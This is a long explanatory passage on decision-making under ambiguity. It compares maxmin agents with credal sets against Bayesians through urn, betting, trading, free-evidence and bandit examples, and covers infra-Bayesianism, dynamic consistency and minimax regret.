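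Refusing the bets is therefore a kind of insurance. It costs $500 if the bookmaker is not hostile and saves $600 if the bookmaker is, so someone whose utility equals money should buy it if the chance of a hostile bookmaker is above 5/11. But a maxmin agent holds that it has no grounds for putting a number on that chance, so it cannot use this calculation to show that the insurance is worth the price.

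### A tennis match with a hidden favourite

Suppose one of two tennis players wins 99 games in 100 against the other, but the agent doesn't know which one. A bookmaker offers odds of 98 to 1 on a single game and lets the agent choose the player. If the agent stakes $1 on one of them, Anabel, and her chance of winning is *p*, it expects to gain 99*p* − 1 dollars. This is a gain of $97.01 if she is the stronger player and a loss of 1 cent if she is the weaker. The same holds for her opponent, so a maxmin agent whose utility equals money refuses to bet on either player. A Bayesian who gives each player an even chance of being the stronger one expects to gain $48.50 from either bet.

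Soares uses a more extreme version, in which the game is already over. A trusted friend has given the agent a complicated logical sentence that is true if and only if Anabel won, but the agent has not worked out whether the sentence is true. The agent may feel that its probability for "Anabel won" should be either 0 or 1. If it puts both numbers in its credal set, it will refuse a bet at odds of a billion to one, even if it can choose which player to bet on.

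The agent can avoid refusing both bets by tossing a private coin and betting on Anabel if it lands heads and on her opponent if it lands tails. This gives it an even chance of winning whoever is stronger, so at 98 to 1 the plan has a lower expectation of $48.50. As with Raiffa's coin, this works only if the agent binds itself to the coin's result and works out its overall chance of winning before it takes the minimum. In Soares's version, nobody can change the game's result after seeing the coin, because the game has already finished.

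A coin toss does not help an agent that can bet only on Anabel. But refusing that bet is much easier to defend, since a bookmaker who knows which player is stronger might offer bets only on the weaker one. The bookmaker cannot exploit the agent this way when the agent chooses the player itself. An agent that refuses both to choose a player and to toss a coin is turning down a very good bet, and no one has identified any protection it gains by doing so.

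In the finished game, Soares's agent included in its credal set the probabilities that it would have if it knew more. By that standard, a fair coin that has landed under a cup would also get a probability of "0 or 1", as would every other settled question, and the agent would refuse almost every bet. A credal set makes sense only if it contains the distributions that the agent's present evidence leaves open. That evidence supports one half for the coin under the cup. A Bayesian would say that it also supports one half for the tennis players, because it shows no difference between them, while a defender of credal sets would say that it supports no number.

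### A habit learned from rigged bets

Critics who think the maxmin rule gives poor advice have to explain why so many people make Ellsberg's choices. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggested that people learn rules of thumb in everyday life, where others can often manipulate the odds, and then misapply them in experiments where nobody can. On this view, Ellsberg's subjects made an understandable mistake, and economists need not change the theory of rational choice to allow for it.

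A reader of Soares's essay gives an example where such a habit would be useful. Someone tosses a fair coin, looks at it and does not tell you the result. You should give heads a probability of one half, but you should not offer to take either side of a bet, because the other person will choose the winning side. A Bayesian treats the other person's offer as evidence about the coin. Someone who avoids bets when others may know more will do about as well, without any calculation.

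In Ellsberg's two-urn problem, the habit is useful if the experimenter picks the winning colour and might have filled the urn accordingly, but much less useful if the subject picks the colour after the experimenter has filled the urn. In the experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues, many subjects chose the known urn, which had slightly worse than even odds, although they could bet on either colour from the unknown one. A misapplied habit would explain this choice, but so would a genuine dislike of unknown odds. The videos don't show which explanation is right, because they did not address whether anyone might have stacked the urn. A better test would be to convince people that nobody could have stacked it, and then see whether they still preferred the known urn.

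Al-Najjar and Weinstein also argued that accepting Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to absurd behaviour, such as refusing free information. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (2009), Marciano Siniscalchi replied that such refusals can be a sensible way for an agent to hold itself to a plan it would otherwise abandon. His defence could succeed even if most people acquired the preference behind Ellsberg's choices from rigged bets, because it concerns whether that preference can be rational. Similarly, even if people have misapplied a habit, an agent without the habit may still have reason to use a credal set.

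### Where to draw the line

Soares's most general objection is that the maxmin agent arbitrarily divides its uncertainty into two kinds. In his view, uncertainty is always in the agent's head, so an agent that treats some of it differently is acting as though that part were out in the world. The Game of Drawers shows how much depends on the division. Suppose the agent is also slightly unsure about the odds in drawer A and thinks the chance of winning could be anything from 0.9% to 1.1%. The table gives each drawer's lower expectation in dollars, with utility equal to money. Where the credal set leaves out the box, the agent considers the two boxes equally likely, and where it leaves out the odds, the agent uses 1%.

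| Uncertainty in the credal set | Drawer A | Drawer B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | B |
| Which box | 3 | 2 | A |
| The odds in drawer A | −96.40 | 6 | B |
| Both | −97.30 | 2 | B |

The agent opens drawer A only if its credal set covers uncertainty about the box but not about the odds. If it also allowed the chance of winning to be as low as 0.99%, it would open drawer B. A defender of worst-case caution might find this reassuring, since real agents seldom know odds so precisely, but it also means that a tiny change in what the agent counts as ambiguous can reverse its choice.

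One answer to the objection is that the evidence determines where the line falls. The coin under the cup is uncertain only in the agent's head, yet the agent has good grounds for giving it a probability of one half and no such grounds for the box. Evidence comes in degrees, so the line is blurred, and nobody could defend the exact endpoints of the range the husband got from the heart-disease websites. But a Bayesian has to defend a single number inside that range. The endpoints also matter less in some problems than in the drawers. In the three-colour urn, many different ranges for black lead to the same two choices.

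A Bayesian can respond by giving each website a weight and averaging their estimates. Defenders of imprecise probability have recently replied that choosing the weights raises the same problem, because the evidence doesn't support any particular weights either. The Bayesian may point out that the husband still has to decide about treatment, and that his decision will amount to a bet at some odds. The defenders answer that a bet need not express a belief. The husband's beliefs can remain a set of probabilities, they say, and he can use a separate rule to choose.

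That rule does not have to be maxmin. Some of these defenders prefer maximality, which rules out an option only if some other option has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. In the Game of Drawers, A is better if the agent faces Box 1 and B is better if it faces Box 2, so maximality permits either. They can therefore keep the credal set and agree with Soares that maxmin gives bad advice about the drawers. This position supports imprecise beliefs but not worst-case caution. However, maximality rules out very little when the set is wide.

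Kosoy's defence draws the line between what an agent can model and what it can't. That line depends more on the agent's abilities than on anyone's taste, though the agent's designer still has some choice about where it falls. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she also raises a technical difficulty with averaging over the set instead of taking its worst member. If the space of possibilities has infinitely many dimensions, it is very unclear what averaging over the set would mean. A critic who recommends an average must first choose the weights, and in her example of the endless sequence of bits, there is no obvious way to give equal weight to every rule that the odd bits might follow.

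### The hot stove

David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) argues that this line causes trouble even when the agent draws it in the right place. Matolcsi describes an infra-Bayesian hypothesis as a law that fixes some features of the environment and leaves the rest to Murphy, an imaginary adversary who knows the agent's policy and does the worst that the law allows. This lets an agent learn that a hot stove burns its hand without modelling the rest of the world, but the agent must then assume that Murphy controls everything else, including the weather.

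Planning for the worst case can make an agent careless after good luck. Suppose each round brings either good news, with no loss, or bad news, with a loss of 1, and touching the stove adds a loss of 0.1. The agent's beliefs don't constrain which news arrives. It could never touch the stove, or touch it only in the round after good news. Under either policy, Murphy, the adversary who chooses the news, does the most damage by sending bad news every time. The loss is then 1 per round, and the second policy never touches the stove. If Murphy sent good news to provoke a burn, he would give up a loss of 1 to inflict one of 0.1. The two policies therefore have the same worst case, and a maxmin agent may choose either, although the second is worse whenever good news arrives by chance.

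Matolcsi illustrates this with an agent that has learned to avoid the stove and believes that an evil deity, Murphy, controls everything else. When the rain stops, the agent suspects a trick and stays away from the stove. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. No trick could be worth giving the agent this much good luck, so it has no plan for the situation and celebrates by touching the stove. A law that accounted for most of the good luck would prevent this, because Murphy would then lose little by adding the rest as bait, and the agent would need a policy of avoiding the stove in that case too.

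Such a law is hard to state in general terms. One proposal is that the stove always burns and that the average loss from everything else stays within some limit, but this requires choosing a period to average over. If the period is a fixed number of rounds, an environment with longer and longer runs of bad outcomes will eventually violate the law, and the agent's original problem returns. An average over the agent's whole life would have to depend on how heavily the agent discounts the future, and Matolcsi shows that laws of this kind can make learning impossible. He finds similar failures in Bayesian learners whose hypotheses leave out the true environment. He considers infra-Bayesianism some improvement on these learners but thinks its current performance guarantees are weak.

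A commenter replied that an agent touching the stove is exploring, because it is testing hypotheses that touching it is sometimes beneficial. Early chemists may have looked just as foolish, but their experiments led to fertilisers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already burned its hand many times, and that a change in the weather should not remove its reason to avoid the stove.

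The commenter granted that an agent can do nearly as well as possible in the worst case and still touch the stove, and suggested a stricter test, that the agent's policy should remain the best one when the environment contains a little random noise. Good news would then sometimes arrive by chance, and touching the stove afterwards would be a pure loss. But the commenter soon withdrew the suggestion, because the second policy passes the test under a more specific law, on which touching the stove brings good news in the next round, and that law and the vaguer one can both be true of the same world. The commenter tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough list of hypotheses can never be certain that a stove only burns, so it may sometimes have to touch one. That would justify an occasional experiment, but not explain why the agent in Matolcsi's story should run one because the sun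 came out.

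## Choosing before or after information arrives

A maxmin agent that chooses bet by bet guards against the worst distribution for each bet. If it plans ahead, it guards against the worst distribution for its whole policy. A Bayesian makes the same choices either way, but the timing often determines whether any Bayesian could have made the maxmin agent's choices.

### Two menus and a coin

In the urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, a maxmin agent whose probability for black runs from 1/6 to 1/2 takes the 0.95 bet from each of two menus, which no Bayesian would do. Now suppose the agent picks a bet from each menu before a fair coin is tossed, and collects only on the menu the coin selects. The table gives the average payoff of each plan over the two sides of the coin.

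| From Menu 1 | From Menu 2 | If red | If black | If yellow | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on red | 0.95 on black or yellow | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 0.95 on red | 1 on red or yellow | 0.975 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.408 |
| 1 on black | 0.95 on black or yellow | 0 | 0.975 | 0.475 | 0.400 |
| 1 on black | 1 on red or yellow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that plans ahead takes the two bets that pay 1, as would a Bayesian who thinks the three colours equally likely. The bets have lower expectations of 0.167 and 0.5, which average 0.333. But the plan's lower expectation is higher than that average, because the first bet does badly when black balls are scarce and the second when they are plentiful, so the two worst cases cannot occur together. A Bayesian uses the same distribution for both bets, so its best plan always combines the best bet from each menu.

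The maxmin agent gets the 0.5 only if something holds it to the plan. Once the coin has selected Menu 1, the bet from Menu 2 no longer matters, and red is worth 0.317 against 0.167 for black. The agent now wants to switch to red, even though the toss has revealed nothing about the urn. It would also want to switch if the coin had selected Menu 2. An agent that switches in both cases gets 0.475, so before the toss it would give up as much as 0.025 to commit itself to the plan.

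The coin also has to be nearly fair. If it selected Menu 1 with probability 0.6, the lower expectation would be 0.443 for the two 0.95 bets and 0.433 for the two bets that pay 1, so even an agent that planned ahead would keep the choices no Bayesian could make. The agent would drop them if it had a second randomising device. It could then take 1 on red or yellow from Menu 2 and, in Menu 1, bet on black with probability 2/3 and on red otherwise, which has a higher expected payoff than the two 0.95 bets whatever the colour of the ball. Planning ahead does not guarantee choices that some Bayesian could make unless the agent can also mix its bets, as Pearce's lemma requires.

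### Trading at a known price

Timing matters in the same way in financial markets. In 1992 the economists James Dow and Sérgio Werlang used ambiguity aversion to explain why many people stay out of the stock market. Greinecker and Kuzmics illustrate the argument with an asset that will be worth either −1 or 1. A risk-neutral trader, whose utility equals money, can buy or short-sell up to one unit.

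If β is the probability that the asset will be worth 1 rather than −1, its average value is 2β − 1. A risk-neutral Bayesian has a single β, so it buys a full unit at any price below 2β − 1 and sells a full unit at any price above. It is content not to trade only at that price. A maxmin trader whose β runs from 1/4 to 3/4 thinks the average value could be anything from −1/2 to 1/2. At a price of 0.2, buying could lose 0.7 on average and selling could lose 0.3, so it does neither. It strictly prefers to abstain at every price between −1/2 and 1/2.

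The smooth ambiguity model gives a milder result. A trader who follows it and thinks β is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4 trades at almost every price, but in small amounts. If the trader's second utility function is φ(*x*) = −exp(−10*x*), it buys about 0.11 units at a price of −0.25, while a risk-neutral Bayesian with the same average belief buys a full unit. Economists have used this kind of reluctance to explain why shares have had to offer much higher returns than bonds.

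### Orders placed before the price is known

In both cases the trader sees the price before choosing. But traders in real markets can also place limit orders, which are instructions to buy or sell if the price reaches a stated level. Greinecker and Kuzmics consider a trader who, before seeing the price, must submit a rule for how much to trade at each possible price.

Suppose that the price is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1 and reveals nothing about the asset's value. The trader could submit an order that copies its behaviour at known prices, buying below −1/2, selling above 1/2 and doing nothing in between. Compare this with an order that buys at every price below 0 and sells at every price above 0. A quarter of the time, the second order makes an extra purchase, at an average price of −1/4. Another quarter of the time, it makes an extra sale, at an average price of 1/4.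 The extra purchases and sales balance, so the asset's value cancels out and only the difference in price remains:

¼ · (value + ¼) + ¼ · (¼ − value) = ⅛.

The cautious order earns 0.375 on average and the other order earns 0.5, whether the asset turns out to be worth −1 or 1. A maxmin trader therefore rejects the cautious order.

The same argument works against any order that trades less than a full unit over some range of prices between −1 and 1. Let *l(p)* be the amount that the order buys at price *p*, with sales counted as negative. A cut-off order that buys a full unit below some price *v* and sells a full unit above it would buy 1 − *l(p)* more at each price below *v* and sell 1 + *l(p)* more at each price above. As *v* rises from −1 to 1, the average extra purchase grows continuously from zero and the average extra sale shrinks continuously to zero, so they are equal at some *v*.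 With that cut-off, the trader buys the extra amount below *v* and sells it above *v*, for a profit that does not depend on what the asset is worth.

Only the cut-off orders remain, and each is the best order for a Bayesian who thinks the asset is worth *v* on average. In the example, the maxmin trader chooses a cut-off of 0, which guarantees it 0.5. A Bayesian with β = 1/2 chooses the same order and strictly prefers it to any other. This is a closer match than in Raiffa's urn problem, where the Bayesian was indifferent between the coin and the bets it mixed.

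### What the result assumes

The general theorem covers any trader who maximizes expected utility when the odds are known and never picks an order if a single other order is better in every state. The trader may be risk-averse and may be unsure how prices and values are related. Whatever order it chooses, a Bayesian with the same utility function and a suitable prior could choose it too.

Pearce's lemma alone would not prove this, because it applies only to an order that no *random* mixture of orders beats, and the trader may have no coin. Greinecker and Kuzmics show that a single order can do whatever a random mixture can. If the trader is risk-neutral or risk-averse, it can replace a random amount at each price with the average amount, which is at least as good. If no single price has a positive probability, the trader can use tiny differences in price instead of a coin. For instance, it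 might buy when some distant decimal digit of the price is even and sell when it is odd. The two menus offered no such substitute, which is why the agent there needed a second coin when the first was biased.

Earlier work showed that, under some assumptions, a Bayesian could imitate an ambiguity-averse trader who sees the price first, but only by being much more risk-averse. With limit orders, the Bayesian needs no extra risk aversion, so Greinecker and Kuzmics conclude that nobody could tell the two traders apart.

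The theorem weakens explanations of market behaviour that rely on ambiguity aversion, because those explanations assume that traders decide only after they know the price. But it is a theorem about models, so it does not show that reluctant investors would trade more if somebody explained limit orders to them.

### Keeping the plan or dropping it

A limit order also binds the trader. Suppose it has submitted the order with a cut-off of 0 and the price turns out to be 0.2, so the order sells. If the trader updates prior by prior, β still ranges from 1/4 to 3/4, because the price carries no information about the asset. Selling at 0.2 could lose 0.3 on average, so the trader would cancel the order if it could.

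The trader satisfies consequentialism, the principle that an agent should judge its remaining options only by what can still happen. But it violates dynamic consistency, the principle that after getting new information, an agent should still want to carry out the plan that was best beforehand. Greinecker and Kuzmics cite Siniscalchi's result that a theory of ambiguity aversion must either give up one of these principles or restrict the preferences or decision problems it covers.

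A trader that keeps consequentialism and foresees its own change of mind will want to place a limit order in advance, to bind itself to its original plan. The order makes it trade as some Bayesian would. Without the order, it abstains at prices between −1/2 and 1/2 and earns an eighth less on average, whatever the asset is worth.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff have proposed ways of updating that keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism. The infra-Bayesian update does this too, by tracking payoffs in the branches that did not occur. A trader that updates this way sells at 0.2 without a binding commitment, because selling was part of its best plan. But if someone offers the same trader 0.2 with no earlier stage at which other prices were possible, it abstains, as Dow and Werlang described. Its choice at a given price therefore depends on which other prices it once thought possible.

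### Paying not to know

An agent that cannot trust itself to keep a plan may prefer not to receive information at all. A Bayesian never has this problem if the information is free. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that looking at free evidence before choosing cannot lower a Bayesian's expected utility:

Σ over *E* of *p(E)* · max over *a* of E[*u(a)* | *E*] ≥ max over *a* of Σ over *E* of *p(E)* · E[*u(a)* | *E*].

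On the left, the agent learns which piece of evidence *E* is true and then picks the best act *a* for it. On the right, it has to pick a single act to use in every case. The agent on the left could ignore the evidence and pick that same act each time, so the left side is at least as large.

Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* how this fails for a maxmin agent that updates prior by prior. Two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. The agent knows that ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but not how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. The agent can accept a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

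Before the agent learns which urn the coin flip selected, the probability of black is exactly 1/2, because a surplus of black marbles in one urn offsets any shortage in the other. The bet is worth 1, so the agent accepts it. If the agent learns that the marble came from X, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because X may hold any number of black marbles. The bet is now worth anything from −1 to 3, so the agent refuses it. The same happens if it learns that the marble came from Y, so the agent can predict with certainty that its credal set will widen. This widening in response to evidence is called dilation.

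The agent will therefore refuse the bet and get 0 if it looks, but accept a bet worth 1 if it doesn't. It would pay any amount below 1 to avoid finding out which urn the coin selected. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld had published similar cases in 2008.

Good's theorem still applies to every distribution in the set. Bradley and Steele explain the puzzle by treating the distributions as members of a committee. One member, Mrs Black, is sure that all the black marbles are in urn X, and another, Mr White, is sure that they are all in urn Y. The table also includes a third member, who thinks that half the marbles in each urn are black.

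| Committee member | Value of not learning | Value of learning if this member decides afterwards | Value of learning if the committee decides by maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Black | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Thinks each urn is half black | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mr White | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

No member would lose by learning the information if they controlled the later decision. But no member controls it, and they all know the committee will refuse the bet whatever it learns, so they all prefer not to learn it.

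Paying to avoid evidence seems odd when an agent could ignore it for free. Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to the prediction. In the marble problem, the agent could commit in advance to accepting the bet whichever urn it hears about, and this policy is worth 1 under every distribution. More generally, free evidence cannot hurt a maxmin agent that chooses a whole policy and keeps to it, because it can choose a policy that ignores the evidence. Siniscalchi's defence of refusing information is meant for agents that cannot commit in this way.

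Bradley and Steele prefer to change the decision rule. Under maximality, an agent that has learned which urn the coin chose may either take the bet or refuse it, since neither is better under every distribution. Looking at the evidence could then be worth anything from −0.5 to 1.5 to Mrs Black, depending on what the committee does later. Paying 0.1 not to look is worth 0.9 to her, which is neither clearly better nor clearly worse than looking. The rule therefore permits the agent to pay to avoid the evidence but never requires it to. This is easier to defend than the maxmin agent's position, but a critic who thinks such payments irrational will still object to a rule that allows them.

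### Rectangular sets

In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead kept maxmin, prior-by-prior updating and dynamic consistency, and restricted the credal set. Their condition, called rectangularity, is defined for a particular sequence in which the agent will learn things. A distribution can be assembled from one member's probabilities for the possible pieces of evidence and, for each piece, any member's probabilities for the rest of the world conditional on that evidence. A different member can be used for each piece of evidence. The set is rectangular if it already contains every distribution assembled this way.

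For a rectangular set, the lower expectation of an act *f* satisfies

L(*f*) = min over *p* in *C* of Σ over *E* of *p(E)* · L(*f* | *E*),

where L(*f* | *E*) is the lower expectation after prior-by-prior updating on *E*. The agent can therefore work backwards from its last decision and arrive at the plan it would have chosen at the start. For other sets, the left side may be larger than the right, because the distribution that is worst after one piece of evidence may conflict with the one that is worst after another. For the bet on a black marble, the left side is 1 and the right side is −1.

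To make that set rectangular, the agent would have to let the contents of X and Y vary independently. The probability of black would then range from 0 to 1 even before it learned anything, so it would refuse the bet from the start. It would no longer pay to avoid the evidence, because it would get 0 either way. But to become consistent in this way, the agent would have to disregard its knowledge that only ten of the twenty marbles are black, because the enlarged set includes distributions on which both urns are full of black marbles.

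Rectangularity also lets an agent that plans ahead keep both 0.95 bets in the coin-and-menus problem. The enlarged set includes a distribution in which black has probability 1/6 if the coin selects Menu 1 and 1/2 if it selects Menu 2. The two bets that pay 1 are then worth 0.333 in the worst case, against 0.475 for the two 0.95 bets. However, a Bayesian can now make the same choices by adopting that distribution as its prior. It would have to believe that the coin flip is correlated with the urn's contents, which is strange but coherent.

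Greinecker and Kuzmics reach a similar conclusion about trading. If the asset's value could depend on its price in any way, a maxmin trader may abstain at every price between −1 and 1 even if it uses limit orders, since the asset might be worth −1 wherever the order buys and 1 wherever it sells. A risk-neutral Bayesian could also abstain if it believed the market was efficient and the asset was worth its price on average. For example, it could think the asset is worth 1 if the price is above some hidden threshold and −1 otherwise, with the threshold equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. At a price of 0.2, the asset would then have a 60% chance of being worth 1, which makes its average value 0.2. The Bayesian would be just as willing to trade, so it again matches the maxmin trader only if it breaks the tie by abstaining.

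### The price of being different

If a maxmin agent makes one plan and keeps to it, and can mix or divide its bets, its whole plan is optimal under some prior. If it chooses afresh each time, it can behave as no Bayesian would, but it loses an amount it can calculate beforehand. The loss is 0.025 with the two menus, 0.125 with the asset and 1 with the marbles. In each case, it loses this amount under every distribution in its set, so it cannot justify the loss as protection against the worst one.

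The consistent agent is still not a Bayesian in every sense, because it may need a different prior to plan for different payoffs. Hill describes arguments about choices over time as the main dispute between Bayesians and their critics. He adds that even if these arguments succeed, one must weigh the weakness they expose against the advantages of credal sets in handling evidence.

### Menus that nobody foresaw

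The dilemma assumes that the agent can make a complete plan. A defender of separate choices can reply that real agents can't, because they don't know which offers they will receive or how likely each one is. Even an agent that knows the possible offers has to plan for 2,046 different histories if it makes one decision after each of ten coin tosses. If its credal set is not rectangular, it cannot simplify the task by working backwards, because the best choice in one branch may depend on what it would do in the others.

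Suppose the agent sees Menu 1 without knowing that Menu 2 exists. It takes 0.95 on red, because it knows of nothing that would hedge a bet on black. Menu 2 then arrives for the same draw, and this time both bets will count. The agent takes account of the bet it already holds. Adding 0.95 on black or yellow gives it a certain 0.95, while adding 1 on red or yellow gives it a lower expectation of 0.817, so it takes the second 0.95 bet. It has now made the two choices that no Bayesian with these utilities could make together, without breaking a plan. It is 0.05 worse off than if it had taken the two bets that pay 1, but it did not know it could take both until after its first choice.

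A Bayesian does not need to foresee Menu 2. Its prior gives black some probability, and the bet that is best under that prior is part of its best plan whatever other choices come up. This is an advantage if the agent has a prior it can defend. Someone who thinks the evidence supports no single prior will object that the agent gains this advantage by settling on one too early.

The reply works best for offers that the agent could not foresee. If the agent knew the probability that Menu 2 would follow, it would take the bets that pay 1 whenever that probability was above 3/4. With a randomising device, it could improve on the two 0.95 bets at any probability above zero. A regular trader also can't claim that the future was too hard to describe, because they know that prices vary and their entire plan is one cut-off price.

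## Learning from limited data when the true world is not among the hypotheses

An agent that can't foresee its offers may still be able to gather evidence before it chooses. How much the evidence helps depends on the agent's decision rule and credal set. With one natural credal set, a maxmin agent learns nothing useful. Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this by treating some of their uncertainty as something data can resolve.

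### A new option that the agent never adopts

Suppose an agent must choose between a familiar option worth 0.5 and a new one that succeeds with unknown probability *p*. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0. Before choosing, the agent sees how many of *n* independent trials of the new option succeeded. It has no reason to rule out any *p* from 0 to 1, so its credal set contains every distribution over *p*.

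A rule for using the data gives a probability of adopting the new option after each possible number of successes. Let *A(p)* be the overall probability that the rule leads to adoption when the chance of success is *p*. The rule's expected utility is

0.5 + (*p* − 0.5) · *A(p)*.

An agent that never adopts the new option gets 0.5 whatever *p* is. Any other rule adopts it with positive probability after at least one possible result. If *p* is 0.25, every result from no successes to *n* successes has some chance of occurring, so *A*(0.25) is above zero and the rule's expected utility is below 0.5. Its lower expectation is therefore also below 0.5, so the only maxmin rule is never to adopt the new option, even after a million successes in a million trials. The method of updating makes no difference, because the infra-Bayesian update preserves this plan and prior-by-prior updating leaves in the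 set a distribution that assigns probability 1 to *p* being 0.25.

A Bayesian can copy this behaviour exactly, but its prior must give no weight to values of *p* above 0.5 and some weight to values strictly between 0 and 0.5. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero, so whatever data it sees, the Bayesian still values the new option at less than 0.5 and strictly prefers the familiar one.

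The Bayesian no longer copies the maxmin agent if both instead consider an option that pays 1 whenever the new option would have failed. By the same proof, the maxmin agent never adopts this option either, but the Bayesian values it at more than 0.5 and takes it immediately. A Bayesian can refuse both options after every result only if it is certain that *p* is exactly 0.5, in which case it is indifferent each time.

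A maxmin agent with a different credal set can learn. Suppose each prior in its set is equivalent to having already seen four trials, with between one and three successes. After *k* successes in *n* real trials, the lowest value of the new option is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 4). Eight successes in ten trials raise this to about 0.64, so the agent adopts the option. But the agent needs a reason to exclude priors that assign probability 1 to a low *p*, and an agent with no prior evidence may not have one.

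### Minimising the largest regret

Another response is to keep every possible *p* and change the decision criterion. Minimax regret picks the rule whose largest regret is smallest. Regret here is the shortfall from the expected utility of someone who knows *p* and picks the better option. The economists Charles Manski and Jörg Stoye have studied this criterion for choosing treatments from trial data. It differs from maxmin even with a single trial.

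| Rule | Lower expectation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ignore the trial and toss a fair coin | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adopt if the trial succeeds | 0.4375 | 0.0625 |
| Always adopt | 0 | 0.5 |

Adopting after a success risks an expected loss of at most 0.0625 compared with the familiar option. A maxmin agent avoids that loss by giving up a possible gain of 0.5.

No rule has a largest regret below 0.0625. If *p* is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75, adopting after a success is the best a Bayesian can do, and its expected regret is 0.0625. Every other rule therefore has a regret of at least 0.0625 at one of those two values. Under this prior, a Bayesian also strictly prefers the minimax-regret rule. With any odd number of trials, the minimax-regret rule is to adopt the new option if more than half succeed, and with 101 trials its largest regret is below 0.01.

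A drawback of minimax regret is that adding a third option can reverse the agent's choice between the first two, because the new option can change the benchmark against which regret is measured.

### The price of robustness

More data does not always remove regret. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) studies an agent that wants to know which of two equally likely states is true. It receives *n* signals, each pointing to the true state with the same unknown probability, called the precision, which is between 0.5 and 1. The agent chooses in advance what to believe after each possible set of signals. Its regret is the expected squared difference between its belief and that of an oracle who knows the precision and applies Bayes' rule.

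A maxmin agent would ignore the signals, because in its worst case they are pure noise. A minimax-regret agent with one signal assigns probability 0.75 to the state the signal indicates, as would a Bayesian who thought the signal equally likely to be perfect or worthless.

Che and colleagues calculate that, in the agent's worst case with many signals, the signals are worthless with a probability of about 0.524 and otherwise have a precision of about 0.5 + 0.8/√*n*, or 0.508 for 10,000 signals. As the sample grows, the worst-case signals weaken just fast enough to keep the agent unsure, so its largest regret relative to the oracle never falls to zero.

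If the precision is instead fixed at some value above 0.5, the agent does learn the state, but more slowly than the oracle. The agent's expected squared error shrinks roughly as e^(−*c*√*n*), while the oracle's shrinks at least as fast as e^(−*dn*), where *c* and *d* depend on the precision. The agent is slower because it guards against signals that are almost worthless, so with large samples it always treats the evidence as weaker than it is.

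After *n* signals, the agent has the same beliefs as a Bayesian whose prior over the precision is the worst-case mixture, but that mixture changes with *n*. A Bayesian would not revise its opinion of a source just because it expected more signals from that source, so one fixed prior can't reproduce the agent's beliefs at every sample size. The result also requires the agent to choose how it will respond before it sees the signals. If it waited for the signals and then guarded against the worst precision given what it saw, its largest regret would not shrink with more data.

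### Robust bandits

The maxmin agent never adopts the new option because it puts every value of *p* into one credal set. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead treat each value as a separate hypothesis and learn which is true. It takes the minimum only over the probability distributions that each hypothesis allows.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, develops this idea for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and observes only the results of the arms it chooses. In an ordinary bandit problem, each arm has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. In Kosoy's version, now called a robust bandit, each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set. An adversary first picks a true hypothesis *h* from a class that the agent knows, without revealing it. The hypothesis assigns a credal set *h(x)* to every arm *x*. Each round then has three steps:

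1. The agent chooses an arm *x*.
2. The adversary chooses any distribution in *h(x)*, and may take account of everything that has happened so far.
3. The agent sees an outcome *y* drawn from that distribution and receives a known reward *r(x, y)*.

The worst-case value of an arm, and the best worst-case value available under *h*, are

*v_h(x)* = min over *P* in *h(x)* of E_P[*r(x, y)*], and *V_h* = max over *x* of *v_h(x)*.

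The benchmark *V_h* is the expected reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis *h* but not what the adversary would do. After *T* rounds, the learning agent's regret is *T* · *V_h* minus its expected total reward.

Suppose the new option's chance of success is 0.8 in every round. An agent that always takes the familiar option has a regret of 0.3*T* over *T* rounds. A learner whose regret grows more slowly than *T* under every hypothesis must therefore eventually take the new option almost every time. It is cautious only about what the true hypothesis leaves open, not about which hypothesis is true.

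Suppose some learner's regret is at most *B* under every hypothesis, whatever the adversary does. Then an infra-Bayesian agent that gives its hypotheses prior probabilities has regret of at most *B* divided by the prior probability of the true hypothesis. If that probability is 0.01, the agent's regret is at most 100*B*. The agent's policy minimizes the average, over the prior, of the largest regret under each hypothesis, so that average is at most *B*. The largest regret under a hypothesis is never negative, because the adversary can hold every arm to its worst-case value, so the other hypotheses can't offset the true one's contribution to the average.

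### Traffic lights and the rate of learning

Kosoy illustrates the setting with a city that adjusts its traffic lights every day. Residents make a stable average number of leisure trips, but whether they go to the beach or the cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves. The city can learn the average number of trips without modelling how people choose between the two.

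Suppose it has learned that there are 100 leisure trips a day and must choose one of three settings.

| Setting | Delay per beach trip (minutes) | Delay per cinema trip (minutes) | Largest total delay (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the beach road | 1 | 5 | 500 |
| Treat both roads alike | 3 | 3 | 300 |
| Favour the cinema road | 5 | 1 | 500 |

The even setting has the best worst case, so the benchmark is a delay of 300 minutes a day.

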